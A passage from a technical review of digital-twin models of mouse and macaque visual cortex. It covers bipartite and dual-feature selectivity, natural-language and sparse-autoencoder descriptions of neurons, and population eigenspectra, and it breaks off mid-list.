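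As expected, the method's images for a simulated simple cell all showed the same stripes in the same place, and those for a simulated complex cell showed the same stripes at different phases. The team then scored 10,228 real neurons from mouse V1 by the average distance between each neuron's images, on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. The scores were spread continuously between 0 and 1.

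### Receptive fields in two parts

Some mouse neurons behaved like simple cells and a few like complex cells. For others, the 20 images looked like different crops of the same texture. Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts, one where the pattern was the same in all 20 images and another where the images showed different crops of a single texture. The team called this bipartite invariance.

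The researchers showed the varied exciting inputs to the living mice and recorded the same neurons again with calcium imaging. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the images produced an average of 75% of the response to the most exciting input, less than the 85% the twin had predicted.

To test whether almost any image close enough to the most exciting input would excite the neurons as strongly as the varied exciting inputs did, the team altered the most exciting input in random directions, keeping the results closer to it than any of the varied exciting inputs were. These altered images produced only 55% of the response to the varied exciting inputs, and natural image patches at a similar distance produced 63%. The neurons therefore tolerated only particular changes to the most exciting input.

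Although mice have poor vision, the differences between a neuron's varied exciting inputs did reach V1, even though the neuron itself responded strongly to all of them. The team tested this by training a classifier to identify which of two such images a mouse was viewing from the activity of its V1 population on a single trial. The classifier was right 80% of the time for the median pair, against 50% by chance.

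To test the two-part description directly, the team built new images from it:

image = m_F · MEI + m_V · T

MEI is the most exciting input, and T is a random crop of a texture optimised for the neuron. The masks m_F and m_V mark the fixed and variable parts and do not overlap. To set the boundary, the team measured how much each pixel changed across the 20 original images and assigned those that changed most to the variable part.

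In the living mice, these two-part images produced 86% of the response to the original varied exciting inputs. Images made from random crops of a texture, with no fixed part, produced 31%. The response also depended on the content of both parts. Filling the fixed part with random pieces of natural photographs cut the response to 55%, and replacing the neuron's texture with another neuron's texture cut it to 74%.

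The team tested several other explanations. Calcium imaging can mix signals from neighbouring cells, which might make one neuron appear to have two parts, but recordings from mouse V1 with Neuropixels electrodes gave similar results. A model with two completely overlapping parts produced less diverse images and weaker responses. The division also did not match the classical centre and surround of a receptive field, and it persisted when the team trained separate models on trials with small and large eye movements.

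### From two-part receptive fields to object boundaries

The two parts usually differed in preferred spatial frequency, a measure of how fine a pattern is. In about 77% of neurons the variable part contained finer detail than the fixed part, and in about 5% the reverse was true. When the team applied the same procedure to simulated simple and complex cells, it found almost no such difference.

The edge of an object often separates a fine texture from a coarser one, so the team suspected that these neurons help detect object boundaries. They took 11,788 photographs of birds in which people had marked every pixel as bird or background, cut them into more than a million crops, and ran the crops through the twins of 1,200 neurons. They then measured how well the outline of the bird matched the dividing line between the two parts of each receptive field. For 51% of neurons, the match was significantly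 better in the 100 crops that excited the neuron most than in random crops with a boundary, and for 5% it was worse.

Birds in photographs differ from their backgrounds in many ways. To find which differences mattered, the team kept the outlines but filled bird and background with artificial stripes of chosen widths and orientations. For 99% of the V1 neurons, the most exciting crop contained a boundary between bird and background, while 83% of simulated simple cells and 75% of simulated complex cells responded best to a single set of stripes. The stripes on the two sides differed only in spatial frequency for 39% of the V1 neurons, only in orientation for 22%, and in both for 38%. The variable part lined up with the finer stripes whether they filled the bird or the background. Image classifiers also contain units that prefer fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other.

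The evidence for boundaries is weaker than that for the two-part structure, because it comes from the twin alone. The team checked the synthetic images in mice, but not the bird photographs or their striped versions. Across natural crops, the link between spatial frequency and predicted response was also weak for a typical neuron, with a median correlation of 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part. These neurons could plausibly help a mouse separate objects from backgrounds, but nobody has yet shown that a mouse uses them this way.

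### Neurons driven by one feature and silenced by another

Searching only for the image that most excites a neuron misses part of what some neurons signal. A neuron that fires steadily in front of a grey screen can also signal something by firing less, and the images that suppress it may have as much in common as those that excite it. A neuron that is nearly silent at rest cannot signal much this way because its firing rate is already close to zero.

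The dual-feature study analyzed the 443 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4 that met its accuracy threshold, a correlation of 0.4. To find neurons that could be suppressed, the study measured the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses to the photographs. Skewness is high when a few images produce large responses and the rest produce almost none. Neurons with skewness below 2, the value for an exponential distribution, were classed as non-sparse. This gave 315 neurons in V1 and 168 in V4, although skewness varied continuously across neurons, with no gap at 2.

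For non-sparse neurons, the least exciting images had recognisable features of their own. In V1 they differed from the most exciting images in orientation, spatial frequency, phase or texture, and often in several of these. For simulated simple cells, the least exciting images were only phase-shifted copies of the preferred pattern, and for simulated complex cells they were a mix of unrelated images. In V4 a neuron might respond strongly to one kind of curve, colour combination or texture and fall below its resting rate for another. The team calls this dual-feature selectivity.

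They used DreamSim, a network trained to reproduce human judgements of visual similarity, to measure how alike the images were. A neuron's ten least exciting images resembled one another more than they resembled random images, and the difference was about as large for its ten most exciting images. The difference was significant for all 168 V4 neurons. Of the 315 V1 neurons, it was significant for 281 with the least exciting images and 293 with the most exciting.

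The team then plotted 200,000 rendered scenes by their similarity to a neuron's most exciting image and to its least exciting image. For non-sparse V4 neurons, a linear fit to these two similarities explained 23% of the variance in predicted responses on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced the two extremes. Similarity to the extremes therefore helps predict a neuron's responses, but it leaves more than three-quarters of the variance unexplained on average.

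The same analysis worked in mice. The team recorded 598 neurons in V1, of which 561 passed the same threshold of 0.4, and 476 in two neighbouring visual areas, of which 438 passed. The non-sparse neurons again had coherent images at both ends of their response range. In both species, an image that strongly excited one neuron was also more likely than a random image to have an extreme effect on others in the same area.

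It is still unclear how a neuron's preferred feature relates to the one that suppresses it. The team saw no consistent opposition between the two, such as vertical against horizontal, and has not yet measured which colours, shapes or textures are responsible. Other work, however, has described the same macaque neurons in words.

### The dispute over model predictions

Most of these results are the twins' predictions. One reviewer of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* objected that the twin had been validated against recordings on the test images but not on the far larger image set behind the main findings, so that "one must trust that the ResNet50 indeed captures V4 selectivity". ResNet50 is the image classifier at the core of the V4 twin. The reviewer also suspected that the suppression might be visible in the thousands of recorded responses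 without a twin.

The team replied that they had tested the images chosen by one network on a second network with different weights. For V1, the second network had the same design but was trained separately. For V4, it had a different design, because another network built on the same fixed ResNet50 core would have shared that core's errors. The second network ranked the chosen images near the top or bottom of 200,000 contrast-matched scenes, as the first had. They argued that no equivalent test is possible with a fixed set of recorded responses. They revised the text but added no analyses, and the reviewer accepted the revision.

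The check makes it unlikely that the images depend on a quirk in one network's weights. It is weaker evidence about the neurons, because both networks were trained on the same recordings and could make the same mistakes about images unlike any in the training set. The recorded responses to test images, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4, are more direct evidence. For non-sparse neurons, the image with the lowest predicted response tended to push firing below the resting rate. The team also cites separate recordings from macaque V4 in which neurons had both preferred and "anti-preferred" images. It would be more convincing to show an animal the images predicted to excite a neuron least and check whether the neuron's firing falls, but experimenters have rarely run this closed-loop test.

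The same reviewer thought that excluding nearly half of the V4 neurons cast doubt on the V4 results. The team attributed the poor predictions to the complexity of V4 and to missing context, such as the cropped-away parts of each image, and argued that keeping only well-predicted neurons makes the findings more reliable. That is reasonable for the neurons they kept, but the results don't show how common dual-feature selectivity is in V4 as a whole, since the neurons that the twin predicts poorly may well behave differently.

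### How the search can mislead

Most studies of this kind select which neurons to analyse, because a search on a badly predicted neuron is useless. The 2019 mouse experiment chose 150 neurons from each animal that had reliable responses and reasonably accurate models. The bipartite team ran its closed-loop tests mainly on neurons with unusually diverse images, which biases the results towards finding that V1 neurons are invariant. The team then repeated the tests on neurons drawn at random from the reliable, well-predicted ones, which made up about 79% of the cells imaged, and the findings held.

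If a twin overestimates the responses to some images and underestimates the responses to others, the image with the highest predicted response is also likely to be one it overestimates, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. The risk is especially high with gradient ascent, which can reach images unlike anything in the training set. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* therefore uses the synthetic V4 images of Bashivan and colleagues to test how models perform outside their training distribution. The shortfall in the mouse experiments was modest, at 75% of the maximum instead of 85%, but that figure comes from well-predicted neurons and images of ordinary contrast.

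A synthetic image that drives its neuron well may still look odd for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Blurring the gradient or fixing the strengths of the striped patterns removes speckle, but it also affects what the final image can look like. The bipartite study therefore repeated its synthesis with different starting images and with a different diversity measure, network and image-generation method. The results for a given neuron stayed similar. Screening natural crops provides another check, and the few that strongly excited the mouse neurons resembled the synthetic images, though the crops were less varied.

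Some researchers base the search on recordings from the living neuron, which avoids the twin's errors. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, an algorithm proposed images to show to macaques, scored each one by the firing rate of one unit in V1, V4 or posterior inferotemporal cortex, and used the scores to propose new ones. The team ran two searches in parallel, each limited to the images its own generative network could produce, to compare how the same neuron's responses directed them. Each image takes recording time, so this method cannot screen millions of them, and the choice of image generator still limits what the search can find.

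## Describing selectivity in words and in sparse features

A search for the images that most excite a neuron produces a set of pictures, but someone still has to work out what they have in common. For a V1 neuron in a monkey, a few numbers describing a patch of stripes capture much of its selectivity, but there is no comparable formula for V4. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried ordinary English instead. Their software wrote a description of each neuron in the macaque twins used in the work on dual-feature selectivity, then tested the descriptions on those same twins. Researchers have also borrowed the sparse autoencoder from the study of artificial networks. It rewrites the mixed activity of hidden units as a longer list of simpler features.

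### From photographs to a written hypothesis

The team analysed the 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons that the twins predicted well enough. For each neuron, the procedure ran once, without revision:

1. The twin predicted the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the team kept the 15 with the highest predictions. For the 343 V1 neurons and 166 V4 neurons with enough resting activity to show suppression, they also kept the 15 with the lowest.
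2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google language model that also accepts images, wrote a paragraph about each photograph, detailed enough for someone to redraw it.
3. Gemini then read the captions, without the photographs, and wrote a short hypothesis about what drives or suppresses the neuron. Its instructions asked for concrete visual terms (a glossy dark ball with a highlight, say, instead of an eye) and for properties that could vary without changing the response.
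4. Gemini turned each hypothesis into 15 varied prompts, and Google's image generator, Imagen 4.0, drew pictures from them.
5. The software rotated each picture through a full circle, shifted it slightly and rescaled it by up to 10%. It kept the version with the strongest predicted response, or the weakest when testing suppression.

The method uses captions because current models compare texts much more reliably than they compare many pictures at once, especially when the shared feature is something like the angle of a contour. To check that the captions kept the important visual content, the team used Imagen to generate images from the captions of photographs. According to a separate vision network, the generated images were more similar to the original photographs than to unrelated ones.

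The V1 descriptions mostly concerned oriented edges, how fine the pattern was, and whether it was light on dark or dark on light. The V4 descriptions combined form, colour and texture. One V4 neuron preferred round, glossy, eye-like shapes surrounded by skin or other organic textures. None of this is new to physiologists, and Lad and colleagues treat the V1 result as a check that the method recovers known properties. The check is fairly lenient because the instructions to Gemini asked about orientation and size.

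### Scores on the twin

The team counted a description as successful if the neuron's predicted response to its best picture, after rotation and rescaling, reached an extreme percentile of the predicted responses to the 1.2 million photographs. For comparison, they rotated and rescaled random photographs in the same way.

| Area and threshold | Neurons | Pictures from descriptions | Random photographs |
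|---|---|---|---|
| V4, above 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above 99th percentile | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, below 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, below 1st percentile | 166 | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, above 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above 99th percentile | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, below 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, below 1st percentile | 343 | 47.8% | 4.0% |

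The random photographs seem to have had fewer chances to exceed the threshold than the generated pictures. A random photograph has a 5% chance of exceeding a neuron's 95th percentile, so the best of 15 would exceed it for about 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without rotation. The reported figures of 8.8% and 8.1% are far lower, which suggests that the comparison did not use the best of 15 random photographs per neuron. At the 99th percentile, the best of 15 would exceed the threshold for about 14% of neurons, and rotation would raise that somewhat. The results for excitation are still well above this baseline. But the 56.6% for V1 suppression is roughly what the best of 15 random photographs would achieve at the 95th percentile, so only the stricter threshold gives good evidence that the V1 suppression descriptions contain anything useful.

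Lad and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the weak suppression in V1. The images that fail to excite a V1 neuron may be too varied for one short description to cover. Alternatively, language or the image generator may be too imprecise to capture exact angles and stripe widths. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The full rotation also limits what the V1 scores can show. Imagen could not reliably draw an edge at a requested angle, so the software tried every angle and kept the best. A description with the wrong orientation would therefore score as well as one with the right orientation, even though orientation is the best-known preference of V1 neurons.

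### The twin as both source and judge

The twin's responses determine both which photographs Gemini describes and whether the description counts as correct. Suppose a V4 neuron responds to fine parallel lines, but its twin has learned to respond to fur, which often contains them. The top 15 photographs will show furry animals, Gemini will write about fur, Imagen will draw fur, and the twin will respond strongly. The description will get a high score despite being wrong about the neuron, because the score measures how well the words fit the twin. Whether they also fit the neuron depends on how accurate the twin is for those pictures.

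Lad and colleagues raise a broader version of this problem. The photographs came from ImageNet, which was also used to train the network inside the V4 twin and overlaps heavily with the training data of Gemini and Imagen. A feature common in such photographs will be easy to caption, easy to draw and well represented in the twin, so all the parts may agree for reasons unrelated to the monkey. They argue that this cannot explain everything, because random ImageNet photographs pass through the same twin and drive few neurons strongly. They are right, but the comparison cannot detect the error in the fur example, because random photographs would do badly there too.

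A second twin with a core trained on different images would reveal some mistakes. The decisive experiment is to show the pictures to the monkey while recording from the neurons described. The researchers would fix the pictures and their rotations in advance, then compare each neuron's measured firing for pictures from its own description, pictures from other neurons' descriptions, and random photographs given the same number of chances. For suppression, they would check whether firing drops below the resting rate. Lad and colleagues call such a test an essential next step and note that experiments in animals have confirmed stimuli designed on similar twins. In the mouse tests of invariance, however, the measured responses fell somewhat short of the predictions.

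### Strong responses and specific descriptions

Even if the monkey's neurons responded as predicted, the descriptions could still be vague. Five per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, so a picture can pass the 95th percentile while evoking a much weaker response than the 15 photographs the description was based on. A description as general as "high-contrast curved shapes" might be enough to get dozens of V4 neurons past that threshold. Scoring each description by its best picture also hides failures, because a description passes if one of its 15 pictures reaches the threshold, even if the neuron doesn't respond to the other 14.

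A specific description should work better for its own neuron than for others, and small departures from it should weaken the response. Swapping descriptions between neurons would test the first requirement, much as the study of two-part receptive fields in mice did with textures. Changing one property at a time, such as the colour of the eye-like shape or its highlight, would test the second. Lad and colleagues did notice one failure of this kind, as the pictures for the eye-selective neuron did not reproduce its insensitivity to background colour.

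There is some indirect evidence that the descriptions distinguish between neurons. For each pair of neurons, the team measured how similar their descriptions were and how similar the predicted population responses to their preferred photographs were. The two measures correlated at 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, compared with about zero expected for unrelated descriptions. When a vision network compared the photographs themselves, the correlations with predicted population activity were higher, at 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1, so the descriptions leave out much of what distinguishes one neuron from another.

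*Can neurons speak?* (2026) starts from recorded spikes. Its system, NEURRATOR, learns to convert the spikes of chosen neurons in mouse visual cortex into the internal code of a vision network. A language model trained on such codes then describes the film the mouse is watching. The description covers what those neurons reveal about the scene, whereas Lad and colleagues describe the kind of scene a neuron prefers. Because NEURRATOR uses recorded activity directly, it does not rely on a twin to evaluate the descriptions, but the language model may add plausible details that the spikes did not contain.

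### Why hidden units call for a sparse autoencoder

Many hidden units respond to several unrelated things, so they can't be described briefly. A leading explanation is superposition, which *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyses mathematically. In superposition, a network that has more features to represent than units represents each feature as a direction in activity space instead of with its own unit. This works if few features are present at once.

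Take two units that have to represent three features. The network can assign the features directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit changes its activity for all three features and the second for two of them, so neither unit has a simple description. The features can still be recovered when only one or two are present, by measuring how well the activity matches each feature's direction and setting negative matches to zero. Feature 1 alone gives (1, 0, 0). Features 1 and 2 together give (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right features but at half their strength. All three together give (0, 0, 0) because their directions cancel.

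A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from examples. It takes the activity x of a layer, computes a longer list z of non-negative numbers called latents, and uses them to rebuild the activity:

z = max(0, W x + b)

x̂ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ + c

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions dⱼ to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises using many latents. In the example, (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both rebuild the activity (1, 0) exactly, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so the first has the lower loss. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also shrinks the latents that remain active. With λ at 0.1, the best value for a latent that should be 1 is 0.95. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents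 for each input.

Olshausen and Field showed in the 1990s that a code with few active elements can explain the receptive fields of V1 simple cells, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) recounts. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) works out when single units should be interpretable. If the causes behind the input are sparse and activity cannot be negative, the best code gives each cause its own neuron when there are enough neurons. When there are too few, it spreads causes over many neurons, but a sparse method can still separate them.

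### Sparse features in a decoder of mouse recordings

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) applied a TopK autoencoder to POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium imaging from 256 mice. POYO+ takes in neural activity and predicts what the mouse saw and did, the reverse of a digital twin. The autoencoder expanded the 64 numbers in POYO+'s final hidden layer into 192 latents, with about 20 active at a time. The team then studied recordings from V1 while mice watched stripes drifting in eight directions at five temporal frequencies.

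POYO+ identified the direction and the flicker speed about 45% of the time each (chance is 12.5% for direction and 20% for speed). Passing the activity through the autoencoder lowered the accuracy slightly, but it stayed above 40% for both. The latents were more selective than the original units. A typical latent was active for 16 of the 40 combinations of direction and speed, compared with 36 for a typical original unit, so the latents were still not limited to one feature each. The team mapped this activity against the direction and speed that POYO+ predicted, which could differ from those of the stripes on the screen.

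Some latents also tracked the type of neuron recorded, which POYO+ had never been trained to predict. Each mouse line in the data carries the fluorescent protein in a particular group of cells. Freeman and colleagues focused on two groups of inhibitory neurons, SST and VIP, and trained a simple classifier to predict from the latents which group a recording came from. VIP latents had more and larger negative weights for particular directions than SST latents, across eight separately trained autoencoders. They link this to the known directional inhibition of VIP neurons.

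They then silenced selected latents. Removing those associated with stripes at 0 degrees mainly harmed recognition of that direction, a result that held across twelve autoencoders. Removing the SST latents cut the accuracy of identifying SST recordings from 0.73 to 0.56 and left VIP accuracy about the same. Some drop in SST accuracy was likely because the team had picked those latents for their ability to predict SST. The stable VIP accuracy is more informative because it means the two kinds of information are at least partly separate. The separation is incomplete, and Freeman and colleagues attribute the remaining SST accuracy to latents that mix both types. These results describe how POYO+ uses the recordings and don't show that mouse cortex separates the information in the same way.

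### Matching sparse features to the human brain

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, fitted an autoencoder to every layer of six vision networks trained without any brain data. They used the λ version of the loss and 16 times as many latents as the layer had units. They then compared the latents with functional MRI scans of eight people, each of whom had viewed thousands of photographs. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each of which pools signals from a very large number of neurons.

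For each voxel, the team looked for the latent whose activity correlated most strongly with the voxel's across the photographs. The highest correlation was 0.76, but the average voxel's best match was only 0.24, which when squared gives about 6% of the voxel's variance, although noise in the scans lowers any such figure. The latents that best matched regions known to be selective for faces, bodies, scenes, words or food also responded to photographs of those things, and early network layers tended to match early visual areas. These results are correlational, since the main experiments did not silence or amplify any latents. A latent and a voxel may both respond to photographs of food but rely on different cues in them.

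*BrainExplore* (2025) breaks the scans themselves into component patterns, rather than the vision network's latents, and uses a sparse autoencoder as one of its methods. It then explains the patterns in natural language, combining this section's two tools. It reports thousands of interpretable patterns, including some that only the autoencoder found.

### How far to trust a sparse feature

Most work on the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders concerns language models, but the problems are likely to carry over to surrogate networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights and found that just 30% of features recurred in an autoencoder with 131,000 latents. The TopK version, which Freeman and colleagues used, depended more on the starting weights than the version with a sparsity penalty. Freeman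 and colleagues repeated their analysis over eight or twelve autoencoders, which supports the overall pattern but does not establish that any particular latent is real.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes this instability look less damaging. In its experiments, the latents that recurred carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and make predictions. Individual unstable latents mattered little, and groups of them covered the same few dimensions each time but divided those dimensions up differently.

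The number of latents is also a choice, and it affects which features an autoencoder finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small autoencoders miss features that larger ones contain, while the latents of larger ones can often be broken down into combinations of latents from smaller ones. They found no size at which the set of latents was both complete and made of indivisible parts. Mao and colleagues used one set of training choices throughout and acknowledge that others might have changed their results.

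Interpretable latents don't guarantee that training found anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. On a test that used five latents at a time to detect a concept, these versions came within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that automatic interpretability scores were much the same when the network under study was random. Claims about latents and brains therefore need both a partly random autoencoder and an untrained network as controls.

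A latent can also look clearer than it is because researchers usually inspect only the inputs that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling each latent's activating examples, then measured how many of them activated it. Of 1,347 latents that scored as highly interpretable, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges confirmed that most of the passages that failed to activate a latent were the same kind of text as the originals. On average, latents from wider autoencoders responded to a smaller share of the new passages. The test closely resembles the one Lad and colleagues ran on neurons, except that it measures the share of new examples that activate the latent, while theirs used only the best example. Scoring the V4 descriptions this way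 would be an easy improvement.

Searching hundreds of latents for links to a label also produces false positives. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) labelled film reviews as positive or negative and compared 512 latents with artificial copies that had the same correlations but no connection to the label. The test aimed to keep false discoveries to about 10%, and 129 latents passed. The study covered one small language model and one task, and the latents that failed may represent something other than sentiment. The method would still suit Freeman and colleagues' search for cell-type latents, which tested each latent separately.

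### Sparse autoencoders and digital twins

No published study seems to have fitted a sparse autoencoder to the core of a digital twin of single neurons yet. Lima and colleagues used linear probes on the hidden layers of their mouse twins. The closest later application of sparse autoencoders to brain recordings may be a 2026 study of EEG models, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites. EEG records electrical activity from the scalp and cannot resolve single cells.

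A twin would suit the method well because its readout is so simple. In the mouse twin of Wang and colleagues, a neuron's predicted response is r = exp(h · w + b), where h holds the core's 512 features at the neuron's position. Replacing h with its sparse reconstruction gives

log r ≈ Σ zⱼ (dⱼ · w) + constant

Each latent then adds a known amount to the logarithm of every neuron's response. If a latent has the value 2 and its direction's match with a neuron's weights is 0.5, it adds 1, so silencing it would cut the neuron's predicted response to about 37% of its former value. The same weights predict which recorded neurons will respond together to an image that activates that latent and few others.

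Experimenters could test a latent by showing such images to the mouse. A latent that passed would have predicted something about real neurons, which a readable list of the images that activate it most strongly cannot do on its own. Work in other sciences suggests that this test matters. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports that interpretability tools have recovered biological concepts from models of proteins but have had much less success with models of gene activity in single cells, some of which do not outperform simpler methods at predicting what happens when a gene is disturbed.

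## Measuring how a whole population arranges its responses

A list of what single units prefer, whether in pictures, words or sparse features, leaves out how the units work together. To study that, researchers usually turn to population geometry, where each point stands for the response to one stimulus. (*Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas* uses a different map, in which each point is a neuron and neurons that respond alike lie close together. That map is better suited to sorting neurons into types.)

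Linear probes, representational similarity analysis and the eigenspectrum are three common measurements, and they can give different results for the same pair of networks. In a made-up example, networks A and B have two units each and view four striped patterns, which are vertical or horizontal and fine or coarse. In A, the first unit responds with 4 to vertical stripes and 0 to horizontal ones, and the second responds with 1 to fine stripes and 0 to coarse ones. B is the same except that the first unit responds with 1 to vertical stripes and the second responds with 4 to fine ones.

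### Linear probes

A linear probe takes the activity h of a frozen network and computes a weighted sum, p · h + b. If the sum is positive, the probe classifies the pattern as vertical. Training adjusts only the weights p and the offset b. On network A, weights of (1, 0) and an offset of −2 classify every pattern correctly, and on B the same weights work with an offset of −0.5. The probe scores 100% on both networks, although orientation accounts for most of the activity in A and very little in B.

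Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier could read an image's orientation from the pixels alone, so its success on a network would reveal little about the network. A weighted sum of pixels usually fails, for the same reason that the linear-nonlinear model fails on complex cells. When a linear probe succeeds, the network has put the information into a form that a single downstream neuron could read. If the probe fails, the network may still contain the information in a form that needs a nonlinear readout.

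### Representational similarity analysis

This method compares two systems by the distances between their points. The experimenter shows both systems the same stimuli, measures how far apart each pair of responses is in each system, and correlates the two lists of distances. Four patterns make six pairs, two of each kind:

| The two patterns differ in | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
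| Stripe width | 1 | 4 |
| Orientation | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 4.12 | 4.12 |

The two lists correlate at −0.44, or at 0.50 if the distances are ranked first, as is common. Identical arrangements would give 1 either way. So the method detects the difference that the probe missed, although with so few stimuli the score depends heavily on how it is computed.

We don't have to match units between the two systems, so we can compare 10,000 neurons with 512 hidden units. But a high score doesn't show that any unit corresponds to any neuron. If we rotate network A's axes by 45 degrees, each unit responds to a mixture of orientation and stripe width, yet all six distances, the probe accuracy and the eigenspectrum stay the same.

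### The eigenspectrum

The eigenspectrum describes how many dimensions the points spread over. If rᵢ is the list of all units' responses to stimulus i, r̄ is the average over m stimuli, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, the covariance matrix is

C = (1/m) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)(rᵢ − r̄)ᵀ

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions, λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, ..., are the eigenvalues of C, and together they form the eigenspectrum. A and B both have the eigenspectrum 4, 0.25, so the eigenspectrum cannot distinguish a network whose responses vary mainly with orientation from one whose responses vary mainly with stripe width.

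In large populations the variances often fall roughly as a power law:

λₖ = c · k^(−α)

With a larger α, the variances fall more steeply and fewer dimensions are important. For 1,000 dimensions with α = 1 and c = 1, the first ten variances add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 and all 1,000 add up to 7.49, so the first ten hold 39% of the total. With α = 1.5, the sums are 2.00 and 2.55, so the first ten hold 78%. Reaching 90% of the variance takes about 470 dimensions when α = 1 and about 40 when α = 1.5.

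### Capacity and smoothness in mouse V1

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, measured the eigenspectrum of mouse V1. They recorded about 10,000 neurons while mice viewed some 2,800 natural images, each shown twice. Random variation between trials would add variance to every dimension, so they kept only the part of the response common to both showings. The variance of the k-th dimension fell roughly as 1/k, so α was close to 1. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the responses still followed a power law after the team removed that spectrum from the images, so the neurons had not simply inherited it.

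A population can carry the most information when its dimensions all have equal variance, because then no neuron repeats what others convey. But such a code would not be smooth, so two nearly identical images could evoke very different activity, and what a downstream neuron had learned from one would be of little use for the other. Stringer and colleagues proved that smoothness puts a lower limit on α.

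A rough version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the images vary along d independent properties. Later dimensions of the code follow finer differences between images, and the k-th one rises and falls about k^(1/d) times across the range of images. Its squared slope, which measures how strongly it reacts to a small change, is therefore proportional to

λₖ · k^(2/d) = c · k^(2/d − α)

The sum of this over infinitely many dimensions is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. For natural images, d is very large and the limit is close to 1. The limit is 1.5 for images built from four properties and 3 for stripes that differ only in direction. The exponents measured in mice rose as the stimuli became simpler and were slightly above the limit, as if V1's responses occupied as many dimensions as they could while remaining smooth.

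Researchers now disagree about how close V1 lies to the limit. Pospisil and Pillow (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. In their simulations, the original method underestimated α, partly because noise tilts the estimated directions away from those in which the signal varies most. Using their method, they found two slopes, a shallow one for the leading dimensions and one about 20% steeper than 1/k for the rest. About ten dimensions held roughly 30% of the variance. An exact 1/k law over 10,000 dimensions would also give the first ten 30%, so the disagreement is about the tail. If the tail is that steep, mouse V1 is smoother than it needs to be.

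The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), adds that both classical and deep network models predicted the leading dimensions more than 25% better than they predicted single neurons, which should encourage anyone dissecting a surrogate.

The reason for the power law is also an open question. In *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) use Fisher information, which measures how precisely noisy responses identify a stimulus, to show that a large population can remain informative even when its code is not smooth. They derive the same power law from a trade-off between energy use and coding efficiency.

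Evidence from other species is mixed. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent near 1 in macaques, but from only 166 neurons. In people, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law across multiple visual regions, while *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) reports that the geometry changes from one processing stage to the next. An exponent of 1 is a useful benchmark for a mouse twin, but a visual model can be good without matching it.

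### Accurate twins with the wrong geometry

A twin can predict each neuron well and still get the shape of the population's responses wrong, because small errors on every neuron, if correlated across neurons, can together change the eigenspectrum a good deal. *Beyond Single Neurons* (Liscai, Luconi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a convolutional twin of the mouse whose wiring was later mapped. The twin's median noise-corrected correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.58 across recordings, not far below what Wang and colleagues reached on that mouse without a shared core.

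They showed the twin the images from the 2019 experiment and computed the eigenspectrum of its predicted V1 responses. For natural images, α was 0.82 in the twin and 1.04 in mice. Over 1,000 dimensions, with those exponents, the first ten would account for 24% of the variance in the twin and 43% in mice. The twin spread its activity over too many dimensions and was too sensitive to small differences between images. The true gap may be wider, because the mouse figure comes from the method that Pospisil and Pillow found to underestimate α.

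Liscai and colleagues describe the twin's representation of natural images as discontinuous, meaning that it would become so if the same trend continued over infinitely many neurons. The twin itself can't be literally discontinuous, because it is a finite network built from continuous functions.

Several plausible remedies failed:

- Training only on neurons that responded reliably raised the correlation with trial-averaged responses by 37% but left the eigenspectrum unchanged.
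- A different set of mouse recordings raised it by 54%, again without correcting the exponent.
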